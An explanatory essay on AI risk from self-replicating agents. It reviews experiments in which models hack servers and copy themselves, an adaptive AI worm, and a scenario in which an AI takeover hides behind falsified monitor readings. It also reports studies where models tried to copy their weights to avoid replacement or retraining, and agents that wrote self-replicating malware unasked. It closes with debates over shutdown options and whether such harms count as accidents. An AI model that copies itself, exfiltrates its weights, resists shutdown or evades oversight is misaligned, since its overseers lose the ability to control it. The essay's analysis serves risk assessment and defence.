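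Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested this idea in a mathematical model where AI systems that share the same technology can all fail together. If only people can restore them, the AI systems can't drive people to extinction, because fewer people would restore fewer systems after each failure, leaving less AI to harm them. This protection weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves. Even while it lasts, the number of people could fall greatly, since the model rules out only extinction.

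Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out what dependence is worth to people in a bargain. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without them. If people receive a share x of all resources, and that is enough to keep them working, the AI has the remaining 1 − x and uses it at full productivity. An AI that cares nothing for people gains from this deal only if

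1 − x > θ.

So people can never get as much as 1 − θ. If the AI could do 20% of its work without them, a deal might leave them with almost 80% of the resources. If it could do 95%, they would get less than 5%, unless they could still do it serious harm. This limit falls as the AI becomes more independent, not simply as it becomes more capable, though Mohseni assumes that greater capability will bring greater independence.

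### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and tried to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

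They examined three routes, starting with nuclear war. They concluded that some people would survive even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease was more worrying. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of germs could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion about this route: "we cannot rule out the possibility."

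The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. According to the team, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would add to the danger.

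To cause extinction by any of these routes, an AI would need four things: that objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without them. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", but he thought it plausible that someone would create an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally". So the AI would have to cause extinction deliberately, even if people had created it by accident.

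RAND's finding about accidents supports part of the control premise, since it's hard to kill everyone without a plan. But the three routes did not include grey goo or mirror bacteria, so the finding doesn't settle those cases. Communities can isolate themselves until a plague burns out, but a germ that lived in soil might still be there when they came out.

Killing everyone is also much harder than controlling them. In May 1940, German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam. The Dutch commander surrendered the same day, and nearly nine million people came under occupation. Conquerors usually want their subjects alive and working, so an AI that would struggle to kill everyone might still be able to rule them.

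### Harm through other people's machines

Pinker's point that an AI would be powerless without human cooperation leaves open how it might get that cooperation. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The worm changed their speed while showing the operators readings recorded on normal days. Its makers owned neither the centrifuges nor the computers that ran them. Stuxnet also reached some 100,000 computers, but it did no harm on nearly all of them because they weren't connected to the equipment it was built to attack.

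*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, describes an imagined takeover that uses the same trick. An AI helps a technology company stay ahead of its rivals by advising on its research, so the company keeps the AI secret. The AI hacks the rivals' systems and installs copies of itself. It then helps to design profitable robots, which governments adopt for their industries and armies because they can't risk falling behind. By the time the AI turns on people, it controls what experts see on the screens they use to monitor events.

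The essay compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which needed some advantages in weapons and resistance to disease, but no magic. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with only about 500 soldiers. Most of those who fought on his side at the siege of the Aztec capital were local enemies of the Aztecs who had their own reasons for joining him.

RAND has warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The AI could gain robot bodies quickly this way, but somebody would first have to build the robots and connect them. The essay also describes automating the economy as the hard part of killing everyone, which supports the argument about dependence. One reader replied that people could stop such an AI by keeping robot factories, weapons and virus laboratories under human control.

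Taking over would depend far more on planning and deception than on copying. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Stuxnet hid some of its activity, but only in ways its makers had planned and programmed.

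### What the control premise rules out

A computer worm with fixed instructions, a bacterium or grey goo can't gain lasting control of the world, however far it spreads, because it can't steer events toward any outcome while people keep trying new ways to stop it. So the control premise is true of every replicator that can't plan.

A runaway replicator could still spread everywhere or do serious damage. Worms have already come close to spreading everywhere, and they have caused serious damage. A replicator could also destroy humanity. A worm is very unlikely to do that, but only because people can live without computers. They can't live without plants, so if somebody built goo that could eat the biosphere, human survival would depend on handling it carefully and responding if it escaped.

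The premise also doesn't cover anyone who can send instructions to the copies, as Conficker's makers hoped to do. And it is much less reassuring about a replicator that can plan. Such a replicator might need people for decades, but it could gain control much sooner by directing them.

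## AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent that could copy itself would be a replicator able to plan, which could weaken all four premises at once. Even if nobody designed it to spread, it might copy itself to help with some other task or to avoid being switched off. Even careful developers might not foresee this, because they train AI models instead of writing them line by line. If the agent escaped, it could notice what defenders were doing and try something else. Lasting control of the world would also require pursuing a goal, which an AI agent could do but a bacterium or an ordinary computer worm can't.

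A capable enough agent would therefore be a single cause that could make all four barriers fail together.

A complete copy of an agent consists of the model's weights, the software that lets the model act on a computer, and the agent's instructions. The copy also needs a machine with enough memory to run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers. But anyone can download and run open-weight models, so researchers who study self-copying mostly use those.

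### Capability and propensity

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group Palisade Research, distinguishes capability, which is whether an AI system can copy itself if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. For an accident, the important case is an agent that tries when nobody has told it to.

The author of an ordinary worm supplies the propensity by writing code that spreads. Someone who deliberately released an AI worm, meaning a worm that uses an AI model to choose how to spread, could supply it with an instruction. But an agent that escapes on its own initiative needs both. If people start agents n times a year, each has a chance p of trying to copy itself unasked, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, then on average

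escapes per year = n × p × s.

If people started AI agents a billion times a year, one in ten million tried to copy itself, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, there would be one escape a year. These figures are only illustrative, but with so many agents running, even a very slight tendency to self-copy could matter once agents are highly capable of it.

### Telling models to copy themselves

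Most experiments test whether a model can copy itself by telling it to do so. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that work, one model succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%, though the study had some statistical gaps. The next year, Pan's team tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves. The smallest had 14 billion parameters, or weights, and could run on a personal computer.

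Pan's team gave the models direct access to the place where the copy would go, so the models didn't have to break in. That makes the result less alarming than it sounds, since ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues examined more of the process in a study the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks, which covered obtaining computers and model weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. They concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but that the models could do many parts of the process and were improving rapidly.

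In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested these steps together. They told each model to break into a test server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy responded to requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
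| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The best-known figures from the study, 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, leave out the runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Claude and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy the larger Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves.

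The smaller Qwen model also produced a chain of copies. The researchers started it once, on a server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. If every copy had kept making new ones at that pace, their number would have doubled slightly faster than WannaCry's did.

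Most attempts fail, however. In a separate series of tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, leaving out refusals. With only one try at each, it would complete a chain of three about once in 1,000 times. But a copy that nobody removes can try again. If it makes a attempts, each with a chance s of success, it leaves on average

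R = a × s

new copies. The population grows when R is above 1. At a success rate of 6%, each copy would need at least 17 attempts, while at 33% it would need only four. An unreliable agent could therefore still spread, as long as it stayed unnoticed and kept finding suitable machines.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI worm that a team led from the University of Toronto built and released on an isolated network. The network's 33 virtual machines imitated a company's servers, office computers and smaller connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. It started with no information about the network. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for a week each time.

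On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest line of copies went through seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70%, and 73.8% appears to be its success rate on the 31.3 weaknesses that it had identified.)

This is slow for a worm. Growing from one copy to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every 38 hours on average, whereas Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. The greater danger is that people can't stop it by fixing one flaw. Suppose there are 20 common weaknesses, and each computer has a 5% chance of having any particular one, independently of the others. A worm that relies on one weakness can enter 5% of computers. A worm that can use any of the 20 can enter

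1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If everyone patches one of those weaknesses, the first worm can no longer spread, while the second can still enter 62%. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) quotes Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise drawing the same contrast. He said defenders used to neutralise a worm by patching the specific weakness it exploited.

Owners may also install new patches too late. The Toronto worm used published notices to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Many owners went two months without installing the patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, so a worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would find many machines unprotected.

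Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. It could also have tampered with any safeguard within its reach, so the researchers put their barriers outside the virtual machines and monitored them continuously. The Xerox worm stopped on command, but built-in limits like that would be much less reliable in a worm that edits itself.

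As further precautions, the Toronto team left out features that would have helped the worm hide, withheld technical details from the paper, and told the Canadian government about the threat before publishing.

### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon spread without using data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expected the number of copies to double only every few days, but thought the copies would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off.

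The researchers' most striking result came from a system that people set up, with no AI copying itself. They bought 15 television boxes for $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, so a paragraph of 100 words would take more than five minutes.

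In a second test, a model with 9 billion parameters got another small model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Ordinary malware can't adapt to a device that its author never considered.

The third test covered the whole process. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines on an isolated network. According to 量子位, it reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The eight machines were cloud computers, although newspapers concentrated on household gadgets, as Nolan (2026) did in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

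GLM-5.2 was spreading a model much weaker than itself. If the weaker model couldn't do the same work, the copies couldn't spread without help. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, assuming these models keep improving at their past rate.

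The study also found that when earlier copies passed on notes about problems they had solved, the success rate in setting up new copies rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Unlike bacteria, agents could pass on what they learn directly, so a population could get better at spreading even if its weights never changed.

But a population of television boxes would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, included more than two million machines at its peak, many of them boxes like these. Two million boxes, working in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 量子位 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of the H100 processors used in data centres, though 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce only 52,000. If it doubled every three days, a worm would need about two months to grow from one device to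 two million. People would have much longer to respond than they had with Slammer, but they would have to find and clean devices in a great many homes.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reports criticism that the company was stoking fear, and notes that its warnings always raise such doubts. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so alarm about open-weight models mainly affects other companies. This is a reason to want independent tests, although the Toronto and Palisade experiments already support its warning.

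### Monitored networks and large models

Outside experts mostly accept that the experiments worked but doubt the results would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said the Palisade team tested its models in environments "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expected far less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

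The researchers agree that their targets were easy. In the Palisade tests, each server had one simple weakness and nothing to detect or block an intruder, and the instructions named the machine to attack. In the Toronto tests, every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences. A worm on a real network would have to search for its targets among well-protected machines while security staff looked for it.

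The size of AI models is another obstacle. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much as Slammer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts think moving so much data around a monitored network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently copy itself this way because it needs too much computing power.

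Few servers on the open Internet have a graphics processor powerful enough to run even the smaller Qwen model at a useful speed. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to an AI worm today is probably finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable.

They expect these limits to weaken as models shrink and powerful processors become more common. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as GPT-5.4 when refusals were excluded, and it needed only one processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The Toronto worm also reached machines too weak to run its model, by running the model on other machines it had infected. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told The Guardian that people are fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

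Monitoring may also work less well than the critics hope. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, while each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Large transfers are normal in places that run AI, so a worm's might not stand out. But the ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusions, including quiet ones, and a worm that moves 100 gigabytes at a time should be easier to notice in an ordinary office.

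Highly capable models are good at breaking into computers but can currently run on few of them, while small models can run on many more but often make mistakes. Nobody has publicly shown one model that can find its own targets on the open Internet, get past active defences, and run on common hardware. Better small models would reduce this trade-off. Claude Opus's score on the Palisade test rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The critics are probably right about the models tested so far, but their objections may not hold for long.

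### Copying without instructions

The evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves is harder to interpret. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no model spontaneously try to copy itself in its evaluations, even as success on its capability tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

This is reassuring, but a test can't rule out rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability p on each run, the chance of never seeing it in m runs is (1 − p)^m, which falls below 5% only when p is greater than about 3/m. Seeing no attempts in 1,000 runs is therefore consistent with a rate of about three per 1,000. If people used such a model a billion times a year, that rate could mean three million attempts.

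Researchers have also set up situations that lead models to try to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues put models that were managing a group of servers under pressure, and more than half tried to copy themselves.

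These situations were artificial, and a model may behave differently when the consequences are real. But some of the triggers are ordinary events, such as a model's upcoming replacement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 within nine months.

In another test, agents made software that copies itself, although nobody had mentioned copying. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other During Simulated Testing*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes agents that each had to convert the same software into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Within four hours, they had detected activity that conflicted with their own work and made self-replicating malware to attack the other agents.

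The agents were making new malware, not copying their own weights. This is still a problem for the origin premise, because AI agents designed the malware, and the people who started them had asked only for routine programming.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also went far beyond their assigned task when they broke into Hugging Face. US Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the break-in as evidence that models are increasingly able to break free from their controls (*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

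Air and colleagues think that training may make agents more likely to copy themselves. Companies increasingly train agents to work towards distant goals on their own. An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running, has more computers and avoids being switched off, so it could learn to seek those things even if no one rewarded it for copying itself. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Air and colleagues acknowledge that current systems may have no lasting drive of this kind, and a company could train against one if it detected it.

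Developers have given self-copying a smaller place in their safety rules even as models were rapidly getting better at it. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It downgraded the ability to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved the same ability from the risks it tracks to a research category, so the ability no longer determines whether a model can be released. Both companies still watch for related dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks.

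### Stopping an AI that has spread

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of possible routes to human extinction, has also considered how people might fight an AI that had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he examined three measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

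One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of data centres would weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. The damage to power supplies could hurt people more than the AI. The explosions would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers.

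Another option is to shut down the Internet, which has no single off switch. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the root servers at the top of its address directory. If all twelve shut down their servers, saved copies of the directory would keep many addresses working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory at all. Physically cutting every connection would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchanges and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the Internet, a problem administrators faced on a small scale during the Morris worm.

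The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" that would find and remove its copies. LeCun described a similar machine in 2019. Vermeer considers this approach more promising than the other two but still highly speculative. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but one with enough freedom to win might itself escape control. Joy raised much the same objection to a shield of nanomachines.

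The hunter would have a large advantage because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. If the estimate for television boxes is roughly right, two million stolen devices would provide only as much computing power as 40 good processors. This supports LeCun's side of the argument as long as the escaped AI is limited to poor hardware, but not if it has taken over data centres.

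In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the Internet to act like white blood cells. Guan and colleagues propose a less risky approach, adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. Owners could run it on their own networks before any outbreak.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to an extreme case, in which an AI has become part of essential systems and can keep running without people. That is far beyond anything in the experiments. He also deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Those could work well against an AI worm that people caught early. He expected planning and international coordination before a crisis to create more options.

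AI companies are building emergency off switches. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A company's off switch works only on computers the company controls, so OpenAI's central stop control wouldn't affect a copy running on somebody else's server.

People would also have to work out what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to establish who was responsible. An AI worm might look like a hostile country's work, and a government that blamed the wrong culprit could start a conflict while the worm kept spreading.

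Because Vermeer found no dependable way to defeat a rogue AI once it had spread worldwide, he concluded that people must prevent such a crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger security for model weights, among other measures. Such security could keep the most powerful models from getting out, but it can't recall models whose weights are already public, including every model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments.

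## Whether the danger should be described as an accident at all

The argument that "nobody would be so foolish" applies to fears of a blunder. It doesn't apply to fears of an attack, since an attacker wants the harm, or to fears of competition, since a company can see a risk clearly and still take it to stay ahead of a rival. Some people who study catastrophic risk therefore object that the argument rebuts a scenario few of them believe in.

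They are mostly right about grey goo. AI is different, because many specialists there do fear an outcome that nobody wants.

### What specialists ranked above grey goo

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways that intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first and accidental grey goo sixth, with nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered germ in between. Bostrom offered the order mainly as a starting point for discussion.

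Bostrom ranked grey goo so low because engineers have many ways to prevent such an accident, such as keeping the machines in sealed containers or making them depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. An attacker would leave these precautions out. He also thought that building a destructive replicator would be considerably easier than building a defence against one.

Bostrom ranked other kinds of accident higher. One is the superintelligence in fourth place, which turns the solar system into a giant calculating machine after its makers ask it only to solve a mathematical problem. Under engineered germs, he mentioned Australian researchers who had tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice. They produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the mice it infected, and even half of those that had been vaccinated.

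Drexler wrote in Times Higher Education in 2004 that he had sketched a worst case in 1986 so that people excited by nanotechnology would also think about its risks. He hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the subject. If he could start again, he would still describe the risk but give it a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he thought would have attracted less attention. He would also describe the desktop factory sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

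Drexler thought the chief danger of nanotechnology lay in what people would choose to do with it in a world of economic and strategic competition, including consequences they didn't intend. In the abstract of their paper, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argue that weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to draw investment. They therefore wanted people to discuss the danger as a matter of arms control. Some journalists found this position hard to summarise. Drexler quoted a Sydney Morning Herald report which said that he now saw "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, included his warning about powerful weapons.

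In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave numerical estimates of the difference. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median answers.

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
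| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's informal poll thought nanotechnology weapons were five times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to kill a million people, and ten times as likely to kill everyone. But the respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't report how many attendees answered. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

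The wording slightly raises the estimates for weapons relative to accidents, because respondents estimated deaths from all nanotechnology weapons but only from the single biggest accident. That can't explain much of the gap for extinction, because extinction could only happen once. Respondents ranked the accident low, but a median of 0.5% means that at least half of those who answered put the chance of extinction through a nanotechnology accident at one in 200 or higher.

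The question about AI didn't distinguish accidents from attacks, and neither does one of the two top-rated risks in a much larger recent survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. Competition between developers tied for the highest severity with AI that has dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack and the ability to spread itself, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

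The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous capabilities and 16.6% from competition if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Their definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, so a very destructive computer worm could qualify without coming close to taking over the world.

### Why the slope is steep

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave a reason to count competition as a cause in its own right. AI risks are usually divided into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly when they want to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, although the causes often go much further back.

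They gave the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's unreliable vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

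The crash was an accident, and better engineers might have prevented it. But the engineers' situation rewarded the dangerous trade-off they made, and other people in the same situation might well have made it too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of cause structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

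Simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose that ten companies each have a 10% chance of carelessly releasing a dangerous replicator, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. If one company becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls only to 61%. If a law or agreement halves the chance at all ten, it falls to 40%. If the risks were unequal, reforming the most careless company would help more than reforming an average one, but rivals under the same pressure might soon take its place.

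A technology can also cause harm this way when it works as its makers intended and none of them wants the harm. Some historians think that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all.

### Krueger's objection to the word

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, as with climate change. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that both terms are misleading, because "accident" excuses developers who should have known better and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are "somewhat selfish" and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

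Suppose that releasing a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The developer's own risk of dying is about the same as from driving a few hundred kilometres, which people do for much smaller rewards. But the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A developer could therefore understand the odds perfectly and still make a choice that is terrible for everyone else.

Several other researchers defended the word "accident" in the comments. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents, as when someone drives with their eyes closed for a dare and hits a shop. John Wentworth associated the word with industrial disasters, in which the risk was often obvious and nobody had dealt with it. Rohin Shah thought that "structural" might excuse people more than "accident" would. He noted that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people blame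 Boeing for them, whereas blaming the structure can suggest that nobody in particular did wrong.

Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and suggested that "unintentional" would probably be a better word in most cases. He mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed and gave the example of a war in which each side orders its AI to win and all of humanity dies in the crossfire. The AIs do nothing their makers didn't want, and neither side has to be a villain.

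Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" implies. If a runaway accident is a spread that nobody intended, it can also be foreseeable, reckless and the result of competition. But Krueger has a practical reason to worry about the word, because people who hear it may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

### Four cases under three descriptions

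In *TASRA* (2023), Stuart Russell, who had argued with LeCun in 2019, and his Berkeley colleague Andrew Critch classified harms by who is responsible. They used a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who create an AI technology. Each "no" assigns the harm to a type, and each "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question about the creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are they a unified group that is mainly accountable? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
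| Do they expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Do they act for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation (if yes, 6. State weaponisation) |

Types 2 and 3 cover most of what people usually call accidents, and Critch and Russell give a laboratory leak as an example of type 2. Krueger's selfish developers belong in type 4. For type 1, Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when share-trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. No single company had caused the crash, and people were able to reverse the damage.

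The questions work equally well for other replicators. The table below applies them and the other two approaches to two real worms and two imagined cases.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Krueger | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Morris worm | Misuse in the break-ins, accident in the damage; poor network security as a structural cause | Reckless, because Morris knew that copies could pile up | Type 2 |
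| NotPetya | Misuse, with some accidental damage; conflict between states as a structural cause | A deliberate attack, and reckless about where it spread | Type 6 |
| A careless release under commercial pressure | Accident with a structural cause | A known risk that someone took for gain | Type 4 if the company foresaw a substantial risk, otherwise type 2 or 3 |
| An AI that copies itself to reach a goal | Accident, with a structural cause if a race led its makers to skip tests | Reckless if its makers should have known better | Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what its makers expected |

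Morris's worm fits type 2 because Morris wanted it to spread without anyone noticing. NotPetya easily fits type 6, but that label leaves out the damage its makers apparently didn't want, including in Russia. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms describe both worms better because they allow one event to have several causes.

The careless release shows a weakness in Critch and Russell's scheme. The scheme counts a company as wilfully indifferent if it studies a danger and goes ahead anyway, but a company that avoids finding out can say that things went worse than it expected. If the label affected punishment, companies would have a reason to stay ignorant. Krueger's standard, that developers "should have known better", avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what they should have known.

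The AI that copies itself is the hardest to describe, because it does on purpose something that its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of an accident covers unintended behaviour, and Critch and Russell's questions concern only the creators, so neither scheme shows that the AI had a plan. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks that other writers have described, records separately whether a human or an AI causes the harm and whether the cause is intentional. Writers consistently describe misuse as intentional human action, but they describe many other risks inconsistently, perhaps because they disagree about them or because the risks are more complex.

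### How an official report files an escaped AI

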